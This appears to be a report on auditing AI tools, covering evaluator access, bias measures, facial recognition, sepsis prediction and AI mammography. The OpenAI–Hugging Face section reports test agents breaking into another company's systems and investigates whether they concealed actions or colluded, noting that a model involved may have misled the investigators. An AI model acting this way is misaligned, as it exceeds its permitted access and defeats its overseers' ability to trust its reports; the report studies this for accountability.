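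The difficulty is deciding who controls publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. Yet two people told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026). The safeguards under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Another source said the details a company most wants to protect are sometimes the ones that bear on a model's risk.

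More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks for full editorial control and for openness about the evaluators' access and terms. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

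Embedding also limits who can take part. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators, who see a lot, with many outside auditors, who see less but are more independent. A company can't realistically embed every journalist and academic who wants to test its product, so embedded evaluators are better seen as a supplement to outside audits than a replacement.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

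In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine how the agents had behaved. This was an investigation rather than an audit, because the researchers had questions to answer but no pass mark to apply. Its terms, described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), still show how access can shape what outsiders learn.

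METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test had contributed to the incident. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. METR's report therefore does not establish whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

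The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, selected by OpenAI. After they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a much larger one on the third visit, bringing the total to about 1,300. The extra time and data led them to expand and revise the report substantially, which supports the argument that an auditor should negotiate for more than access to the model. To check the final set, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the actions that had produced them. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant message activity. Because most of the transcripts lacked small pieces and some seemed to stop early, they estimated that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of that activity.

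The investigators could not query the main model involved in the incident, which OpenAI said it had locked away from its own researchers too. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could ask for more data and received some. They interviewed nine of OpenAI's researchers. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the transcripts. One of the models that had taken part in the incident did much of this analysis, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

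OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from the high-level scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version had more than 100. METR stated that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Without that statement, readers could not tell whether the redactions mattered. METR also admitted that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected its judgement calls during editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

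### Researchers without an invitation

Many important audits began without the company's consent, and those auditors have had little legal protection. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), the computer scientist Deb Raji described how some companies had used anti-hacking laws or civil lawsuits to stop outsiders from collecting data. Even a weak case can deter a university researcher or a small charity that cannot afford a legal defense.

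One remedy is a safe harbour, a law or binding promise that protects people who test a system in good faith and follow set conditions. For audits like the résumé studies, it would have to permit invented applicants, which a website's terms of use may forbid. It would also need to stop companies from closing researchers' accounts, since that can end a study without a lawsuit. An attacker could pose as a researcher to claim this protection, but conditions such as limits on collecting personal data and a duty to report dangerous flaws privately first can help.

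Raji proposed going beyond protection, with a national incident-reporting system to help decide what to audit, an oversight board to certify auditors, and a regulator to arrange certified auditors' access to company data. The US Federal Trade Commission seemed a suitable regulator because it already had powers to obtain information from companies. Certification would make it easier to trust auditors with sensitive records, but it could exclude journalists and community groups, so a safe harbour would still be useful to people without a certificate.

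The EU's Digital Services Act already gives some researchers a way to get data from companies. Cen and Alur note that this access lets researchers examine matters that regulators may not have considered. Under Article 40 of the Act, as adopted in 2022, researchers apply to a national regulator for data to study systemic risks in the EU. The regulator checks that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure, then requests the data from the company. If disclosure would endanger trade secrets or security, the company can ask the regulator to change the request, but it must propose another way to provide what the researchers need.

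This right covers only very large online platforms and search engines. A researcher could use it to study how a large social network recommends posts, but not to obtain the records of a welfare agency's fraud model or a hiring vendor's scoring tool.

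## Testing for bias

An auditor who has a tool's decision records can compare how the tool treats different groups. Measures of bias can give opposite results for the same tool, so the auditor has to choose one and then judge how firm a conclusion the data can support.

### Measures of bias

Auditors can calculate some measures of bias from the tool's decisions alone, but others also require the real outcome, such as whether a defendant reoffended. A false positive is a person the tool flags who does not have the outcome, and a false negative is a person who has the outcome but whom the tool does not flag.

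| Measure | Formula | Needs real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | People selected in the group ÷ people in the group | No |
| Impact ratio | The group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate | No |
| Demographic parity gap | Selection rate of A − selection rate of B | No |
| False-positive gap | FPR of A − FPR of B, where FPR = false positives ÷ everyone without the outcome | Yes |
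| False-negative gap | FNR of A − FNR of B, where FNR = false negatives ÷ everyone with the outcome | Yes |
| Calibration by group | For every score s, the share of people scoring s who have the outcome is the same in A and B | Yes |

For a tool that looks for welfare fraud, the false-positive rate is the share of honest claimants it flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of fraudulent claims it misses.

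### Why the measures conflict

Groups often differ in their base rate, p, which is the share of people who have the outcome. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged people who have it. PPV plays the part of calibration for a tool that gives a flag instead of a score. Within any group, these quantities obey an identity:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1−FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that number by the (1−p)N people without the outcome gives the false-positive rate, as stated in the identity. So if two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the tool produces no false positives.

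In the version of the records behind the COMPAS dispute that Barach (2026) analysed in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, 52.3% of Black defendants and 39.1% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Because of this difference, a score with a positive predictive value of 65% and a false-negative rate of 35% for both groups would have a false-positive rate of 38% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants.

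A different score with equal error rates, an FPR of 25% and an FNR of 35% in each group, would flag 46% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants, which is a parity gap. Among those flagged, the prediction would be correct for 74% of Black defendants but only 63% of white defendants. ProPublica and the developer of COMPAS were each defending a reasonable standard, but no imperfect score could have met both while the recorded base rates differed.

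The recorded base rates may be wrong. A record of reoffending usually depends on an arrest, so if the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's base rate will look too high. The identity still holds for the recorded figures, but an auditor can't use it to excuse a gap without asking how the records were produced.

### Choosing a measure

Auditors lack the data for some measures of bias. An employer never learns how well rejected applicants would have done the job, so an auditor usually can't calculate a hiring tool's false-negative rate. For this reason, *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) uses only measures of selection.

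When outcome data exist, the auditor can ask which mistake does the most harm, and to whom. A false fraud flag can put an honest claimant under investigation, so the auditor should first compare false-positive rates across groups. In medical triage, the worse mistake is to send a seriously ill patient to the back of the queue, so the comparison of false-negative rates matters more. If decision-makers read a score as a probability, as a lender might when setting an interest rate, calibration matters most.

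Selection rates can hide unfair treatment. A tool that chose the best-qualified men and the same proportion of women at random would have a perfect impact ratio of 1. A gap in selection rates is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself show that the tool is unfair, because it may reflect a real difference in relevant qualifications. The auditor should name the main measure before seeing the results, and publish the other measures and the base rates alongside it.

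### The four-fifths rule

Suppose a tool selects 400 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 170 of 500 from group B. The selection rates are 40% and 34%, so the parity gap is six percentage points. Group B's impact ratio is 0.34/0.40, or 0.85, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule, which requires at least 0.80.

A different set of applicants would have given a slightly different ratio, so the auditor should report an interval. The usual method uses the logarithm of the ratio. The logarithm of 0.85 is −0.163, and its standard error is √(0.60/400 + 0.66/170), or about 0.073. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, then converting back, gives a 95% interval of about 0.74 to 0.98.

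The interval does not include 1, so the gap between the groups is statistically significant. But it does include values below 0.8, so the auditor cannot rule out that the true ratio fails the rule. At the same selection rates, the auditor would need roughly 5,600 applicants from A and 2,800 from B for the whole interval to lie above 0.8. A report that gave only the word "pass" would omit both the gap between the groups and the uncertainty about the true ratio.

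One criticism of the rule is that it ignores sampling error. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) observe in *AgentFairBench* that this makes the rule usable in enforcement but easy to trigger with a small sample. Another problem is that the ratio depends on whether the auditor counts passes or rejections. If a tool passes 99% of group A and 96% of group B, the impact ratio is 0.97, but the tool rejects people from group B four times as often.

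Watkins, McKenna and Chen object to how computer scientists use the four-fifths rule. In US law, the rule is one part of a longer inquiry into disparate impact, in which an employer can defend a practice as necessary for the job and a claimant can point to a less harmful alternative. Developers of fairness software have turned it into a stand-alone metric. An auditor can reasonably use 0.8 as a warning level, but should not present it as the line between legal and illegal.

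### Scores without a cut-off

Some tools only score applicants, and the employer decides how to use the scores. New York City's first draft rules for such tools would have had auditors compare each group's average score. The revised rules have them compare the share of each group that scores above the overall median, which is equivalent to assuming that the employer selects the top-scoring half of applicants.

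Filippi and colleagues, who work for the AI auditing company Holistic AI, argue that both of New York's measures can miss large differences between groups. In one of their examples, two groups have the same average and median score, 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. Both measures equal 1, which suggests perfect fairness. But if the standard deviations are 5 and 15, a cut-off of 60 selects about 2% of the first group and 25% of the second. A cut-off of 40 puts the second group at a disadvantage instead.

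Filippi and colleagues also found the problem in real data. A recruitment company had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100, with a cut-off of 50, and the data covered 77,460 candidates. They checked each model for bias by sex and by ethnicity, 20 checks in all. In four of the checks, some group's impact ratio was below 0.8 on one measure but not the other, and in three of those four it was below 0.8 only at the real cut-off. For one model, candidates of two or more ethnicities had an impact ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the real cut-off.

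Filippi and colleagues propose two replacements. One averages the impact ratio over every possible cut-off, and the other gives the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For the model above, the ratio was at least 0.8 at 65% of cut-offs for candidates of two or more ethnicities, but at only 33% for Black candidates. These measures are more informative than a single ratio at the median, but in their simplest form they give equal weight to cut-offs that no employer would choose. If the cut-off is known, the auditor should use it, as Filippi and colleagues agree. Otherwise, the most useful result is probably a graph of the ratio over the range of cut-offs that customers use.

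### Applicants whose group is unknown

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and leaving them out can change the result. Add 200 applicants of unknown group to the earlier example, and suppose the auditor doesn't know how many of them the tool selected. B's selection rate is lowest if all 200 belong to B and the tool rejected every one, and highest if all 200 belong to B and the tool selected every one. With a_sel selected out of a_app known applicants in the group, and x unknown applicants, the bounds are:

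a_sel/(a_app + x) to (a_sel + x)/(a_app + x)

For B, this gives a rate between 170/700 and 370/700, or 24% to 53%. Dividing by A's rate of 40% gives an impact ratio between about 0.61 and 1.32. At the top of that range, B is the favoured group and A's ratio is 0.76, which fails the rule. The same records are therefore compatible with adverse impact against either group.

The auditor can usually find out how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, but the range of possible ratios can still be wide. If the tool selected 76 of the 200, which matches the average rate for the other applicants, B's ratio could be anywhere from 0.62 to 1.20, depending on who belongs to which group. Those limits are extreme cases, and the true ratio is probably well between them. An auditor who wants a narrower range has to argue that people who withheld their details resemble those who gave them, and the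 report should state that assumption.

Auditors can instead estimate each person's race from their surname and address. This can work tolerably for averages over a large population, but it misclassifies many individuals, and those mistakes may be related to how the tool treats them. A voluntary survey gives better data, but only about the people who answer it.

The law can make these gaps hard to fill. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on that list, so auditors can study them more easily. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems use the protected kinds of data to detect and correct bias, but only when other data won't do. Providers must also limit sharing of the data and delete it afterwards. US equal credit rules generally stop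 lenders from asking about race or sex outside mortgage lending. These laws are meant to prevent discrimination and misuse, but they can leave a lender unable to show whether its model discriminates. A sensible arrangement is for the auditor or another separate body to hold the sensitive data, so that the people who run the tool never see it.

### Paired tests

A paired test does not require applicants' personal data. The auditor submits two or more applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as the name. The test can show that the signal itself changed the result, as Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment did.

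Morla and colleagues wrote fictional profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage, and gave each one names typical of white, Black and Hispanic men and women. They collected 7,909 decisions from four language models, three from one company and a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They also varied the instructions, for example by asking the model to reason before deciding.

An auditor has to separate bias from noise, since a language model's scores vary from run to run. Morla and colleagues failed to do this in an earlier draft. They compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores with the typical difference between two runs on an identical profile. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as a sign of substantial bias. But the gap is usually wider among six random numbers than between two. With normally distributed noise, the ratio is 2.25 even if names have no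 effect, so almost all of the apparent bias was an artefact.

The improved test shuffles the group labels within each set of six applications 10,000 times. If names don't matter, the gap between group averages under the real labels should be typical of the gaps under the shuffled ones. After a correction for running many tests, names had a detectable effect in 4 of 34 combinations of model, domain and instructions, all in hiring. In each of the four, applications with names that suggested a white man scored lowest, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group.

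These effects are small, but a small difference in scores can matter near a cut-off. In one of the four combinations, the model advanced 50.0% of the applications with white male names and 64.6% of those with Black female names. The impact ratio was 0.77, below four-fifths. Morla and colleagues avoid generalising because they had only 24 hiring profiles and 12 in each of the other domains. They used five names per group, so they could not fully separate the effect of a group from the effects of particular names. The results still show why auditors should test for bias in both directions, since an auditor who looked only for discrimination against Black or female applicants would have missed this disparity.

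A name also suggests social class, and some names are more familiar than others, so such a test measures the response to everything the name conveys. Results also depend on the surrounding details. Morla and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which instructions to avoid bias reduced disparities in simple hiring prompts but stopped working when the researchers added realistic context. Finding no bias on short invented profiles is therefore weak evidence that a tool is unbiased when it reads full applications.

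### Proxies

A paired test can also miss bias that enters through proxies, which are features that carry information about group membership, such as a postcode or a gap in employment. If a tool penalises career breaks, changing "John" to "Joan" on a résumé without a break will not reveal this bias, even if the tool rejects many women who took time off to raise children.

Barach's experiment gives a rough idea of how much a paired test can miss. It used US census records and treated an income above $50,000 as a successful application. Barach trained a simple model on the records, including each person's sex, race and whether they were over 40, then reset those three attributes to a common baseline and scored everyone again. The decision changed for 8.0% of people, mostly from approval to rejection. Only 0.90% went from rejection to approval.

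Before any correction, the model's impact ratio for women was 0.078. Replacing every changed decision with its new version raised the ratio to 0.449, still far below 0.8. Barach attributes the remaining gap to features such as education and working hours, which the model treats as merit but differ between men and women. The figures imply that the correction withdrew far more approvals than it granted. An auditor who reports an improved ratio should therefore say whether the disadvantaged group did better or the other group did worse.

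Barach trained the model for the experiment, so the exact numbers won't carry over to real hiring tools, but the method is still useful in practice. An auditor who reviewed the 5% of decisions with the largest change in score would find 55% of the people denied approval because of their protected attributes, compared with 6% from reviewing the same number of cases chosen by group membership.

Removing a proxy is not always right, because the proxy may also carry legitimate information, as working hours may for some jobs. The auditor can measure how much each feature contributes to the gap and how much accuracy the tool would lose without it, but someone still has to decide whether the job justifies using it. It is useful to combine a paired test, which isolates the effect of the signal, with a comparison of real selection rates, which includes the effects of proxies.

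### Police facial recognition in the UK

British police use software to compare pictures of unknown suspects, for example from security cameras, with custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they run about 25,000 searches a month on a national database of roughly 19 million images. The software returns the photographs whose similarity to the suspect's picture exceeds a match threshold.

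The government commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test this software, and the laboratory describes the test in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs that was balanced by sex and between Asian, Black and white people. The volunteer was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent from it in 3,914, where any match was a false positive.

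| Match threshold | Correct matches, everyone | False positives, everyone | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

The size of the bias depends on the threshold and the metric. At 0.80, the false-positive rate for Black women was about 100 times the rate for white women, a gap of ten percentage points. At 0.70, it was five times as high, but the gap had grown to 57 points. An auditor who reported only the ratio would make the lower threshold look fairer, although it produced far more false matches for both groups.

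At 0.90 the false positives disappeared, but the software missed 13.1% of the Black volunteers who were in the database, compared with 8.7% of the white volunteers and 2.1% of the Asian volunteers. A false positive can make a suspect of someone whose photograph happens to be in the database, while a missed match may leave a crime unsolved. There is a good case for giving false positives priority, but the police also have an obvious interest in avoiding missed matches.

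Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was biased and ordered a higher threshold for potential matches. They reversed the order the next month, after forces complained that the software was producing fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that gave a potential match from 56% to 14%.

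The authorities would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The Home Office says that when a person is in the database, the software finds them in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that success rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps in false positives were large. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the Home Office's statement that the software is more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances".

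The Home Office also relies on a trained user and an investigator to review each match, but the laboratory did not test how well these checks work. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on the matches. Wilding and Booth's *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* describes how one man, Alvi Choudhury, spent close to ten hours in custody over a burglary in a city he had never visited. An audit of the software alone would not show how often this happens.

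The mix of people the police search for also affects who appears among the false matches. The laboratory estimated that if search pictures were used in proportion to arrests, Black women would make up 9% of the top-ranked false matches at a threshold of 0.70, although they account for about 1% of the arrests in the data. The real database has a different mix of people from the test database, so the true share could be higher or lower. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm and says the police can use it at settings with no significant variation between groups.

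### Small and intersecting groups

The facial recognition test also shows why auditors should test combinations of characteristics. At a threshold of 0.80, the false-positive rate was 3.8% for women and 5.5% for Black people, but 9.9% for Black women. An auditor who examined sex and ethnicity only separately would have found a problem but badly underestimated it for Black women, the group most affected.

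Combining characteristics makes the groups smaller and the estimates less certain. The test included 60 Black women, and the standard error of their rate was 2.6 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 5% to 15%. To solve this, the auditor needs to test more people rather than add photographs of the same people, because the software may have trouble with a particular person's face every time.

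Small samples are a particular problem if the auditor treats "not statistically significant" as a pass. The National Physical Laboratory considers a system equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. Under that rule, testing fewer people makes a system more likely to pass. A better approach is to set the largest acceptable gap in advance and require the whole confidence interval for the gap to lie below it.

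Two tests of live facial recognition, which scans people as they walk past a camera, illustrate the danger. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* summarises a laboratory test in which the differences between groups were not significant at two of the three thresholds examined, 55 and 63. Cambridge researchers later tested the technology for Essex Police on the street, using 188 actors. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black people on a watchlist than people from other groups. In the laboratory test, Black men had been matched most often and white men least, but the difference was not significant.

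The Cambridge study found only six false matches. Four were of Black people, who made up a quarter of the sample. If false matches were independent and equally likely for everyone, four or more of the six would be of Black people about 4% of the time. This suggests a racial gap, but six cases are too few to estimate its size. Essex Police paused its use of the cameras, then revised its procedures and said it was confident enough to resume.

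Testing many groups increases the risk of a false alarm. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. Corrections for multiple tests reduce this risk but make real gaps harder to detect. Even when a group is small, the auditor should publish its counts and confidence interval, and can add a paired test or recruit more people from that group. Leaving out small groups would hide results that the overall average is least likely to reflect.

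### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Some agencies have used fraud models without testing them for bias. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city of Rotterdam said it had never run code to check whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

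Amsterdam's Smart Check model helped caseworkers decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city said in its public register of algorithms that it hoped to spare people unnecessary investigations and keep assistance affordable. When tests showed bias, the city revised the model before trying it on live applications.

Some biases remained in the pilot after the correction, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The original model had unfairly targeted migrants and men, according to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a secondary account. It reports that after the developers reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others, the errors fell on Dutch nationals and women instead. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* adds that the model was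 no more effective than the caseworkers it was meant to replace.

A correction might work on old data and fail in a pilot for several reasons. Reweighting fits the model to one set of past cases, and new applicants may differ from them. Correcting for one characteristic can also shift errors onto another, especially if the developers measure each separately. The old records may also be a poor guide because, before Smart Check, caseworkers chose which applications to investigate, so the city would have had no confirmed outcome for most of the applicants they didn't investigate. An auditor working from such records can't be sure how often the model would wrongly flag an ordinary applicant.

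A live pilot can fill that gap if the agency investigates a random sample of applications as well as the flagged ones. The random sample supplies outcomes for people whom neither the model nor a caseworker flagged, which the auditor needs to estimate the false-positive rate for each group. Because this means investigating some people without grounds for suspicion, the agency should make the sample no larger than the estimate requires and keep the checks light. Amsterdam ran its pilot before relying on the model. It later gave reporters several versions of the model and data from the pilot in response to a public records request, so outsiders could examine the failure.

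## Testing reliability

To test reliability, the auditor checks whether a tool performs as well in actual use as its developer claims, and whether it keeps doing so. Even a tool that treats every group alike needs this test, because it can still be wrong too often to be worth using.

### The steps

1. **Restate the claim in testable form.** For example, at a stated alert level, the tool flags 80% of the patients who develop sepsis before a doctor starts treating them.
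2. **Measure performance on local data.** External validation means testing a system on people and places that its developer did not use to build it. The most useful records come from the hospital or agency that will use the tool.
3. **Check calibration and subgroups.** A tool is calibrated if about 20 of every 100 people to whom it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the condition. Besides error gaps between demographic groups, the auditor looks for weak results in particular wards, offices or kinds of case.
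4. **Change the conditions.** The auditor might remove a laboratory result, use a poor scan or reword a question.
5. **Repeat the runs.** This matters most for language models, because their answers vary.
6. **Monitor drift.** Drift is a change in performance after launch, as the people, the records or the staff's habits change.

Auditors should check calibration separately from AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer halved every risk score from a well-calibrated model, the AUROC would stay the same, but a doctor who read the new scores as probabilities would underestimate patients' risk.

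### Sensitivity, specificity and base rates

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool does not flag. Positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are right, also depends on the base rate p:

PPV = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and a hospital uses it on 10,000 people.

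| | 2% have the condition | 10% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 200 | 1,000 |
| Correct alarms | 160 | 800 |
| People without the condition | 9,800 | 9,000 |
| False alarms | 490 | 450 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 160/650, about 25% | 800/1,250, or 64% |

A vendor could test this tool in a specialist clinic, where 10% of patients have the condition, and sell it to a general hospital, where 2% do. Its sensitivity and specificity might be the same in both places, yet three out of four alarms at the general hospital would be false. A test set with equal numbers of people with and without the condition would be even more misleading, because 94% of alarms would be right. An auditor should therefore ask for the base rate in the developer's test data and recalculate the predictive value for the place where people will use the tool.

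### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital, covering 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63, which means that given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would score the patient with sepsis higher only 63% of the time.

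At the alert level the researchers examined, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709 (67%). About 12% of its alerts were right, so staff had to assess eight patients to find one case. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time, and these were the patients an alert was most likely to help.

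Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A model built this way can score well by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened.

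Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong and said the two sides had defined sepsis differently. The Michigan definition is better for a hospital deciding whether to buy the model, because an alert does little to help a doctor who has already started treatment.

A model's result at one hospital doesn't show how well it works at others. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), external validations of Epic's first sepsis model have found AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with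 several illnesses.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in November 2022. It learns from each hospital's own records and, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, starting when each system switched it on. The old model ran silently alongside it for comparison.

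The new version was better at all four sites. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and roughly matched the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But the results varied considerably between them.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis, among those analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
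| Cut-off score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than at Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The cut-offs also do not transfer between hospitals. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

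An auditor should always check which patients a sensitivity figure excludes, as the last row of the table shows. The new model isn't reliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases, so a cut-off that caught 60% of the remaining cases caught only about 42% of all cases.

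The AUROCs in the table count each visit once. When the researchers instead judged every 15-minute score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. Over 12 hours, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case caught. Muting repeat alerts reduces the workload but does not make the alerts more accurate. Wong, Currey and colleagues also compared performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. It mostly followed each group's rate of sepsis, and they found no other major differences.

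The new version fixed several faults that outsiders had found in the original, but it replaced the original slowly. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Drift

A tool can pass every test at launch and get worse later. A hospital may change how it records blood tests, or a recession may bring different applicants to a benefits office. The first signs are often changes in the inputs or in the number of alerts, because outcomes take longer to observe.

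It takes time to tell drift from chance. Suppose a hospital gets 200 alerts a month, and 25% are normally right. The standard error for one month is about three percentage points, so a fall to 20% could easily be luck. Over six months and 1,200 alerts, the standard error is 1.25 points, and the same fall would be hard to explain by chance.

The tool can also change the data that the auditor uses to judge it. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection before it becomes sepsis, the alert will look like a false alarm. An alert can instead make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a test for infection, and an alert might prompt those orders. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the launch, which is reassuring but not conclusive.

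One remedy is a silent trial, in which the tool scores live cases but staff do not see the scores. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently at the same time, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. A silent trial is therefore easier to run before a tool first goes live, and an auditor involved early should ask for one.

### What a randomised trial adds

Even an accurate tool may do no good if staff ignore it or would have made the same decision without it. The sepsis researchers say they did not design their 2026 study to measure effects on outcomes such as deaths. To find out whether using a tool changes what happens to people, researchers need to compare them with similar people for whom nobody used it.

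*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that compared breast cancer screening with and without AI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and helped them spot possible cancers.

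Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% in the control group. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Breast cancer is rare among women screened, so even this specificity produces many false alarms. By these figures, only about three in ten of the women flagged in the AI group had cancer.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88. Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12% reduction. But the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate might have been somewhat higher with AI. The researchers set out to show that AI was not more than 20%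 worse, and they did. The same article reports interim results in which AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Together, these results make a strong case for using the system, even without a proven fall in interval cancers.

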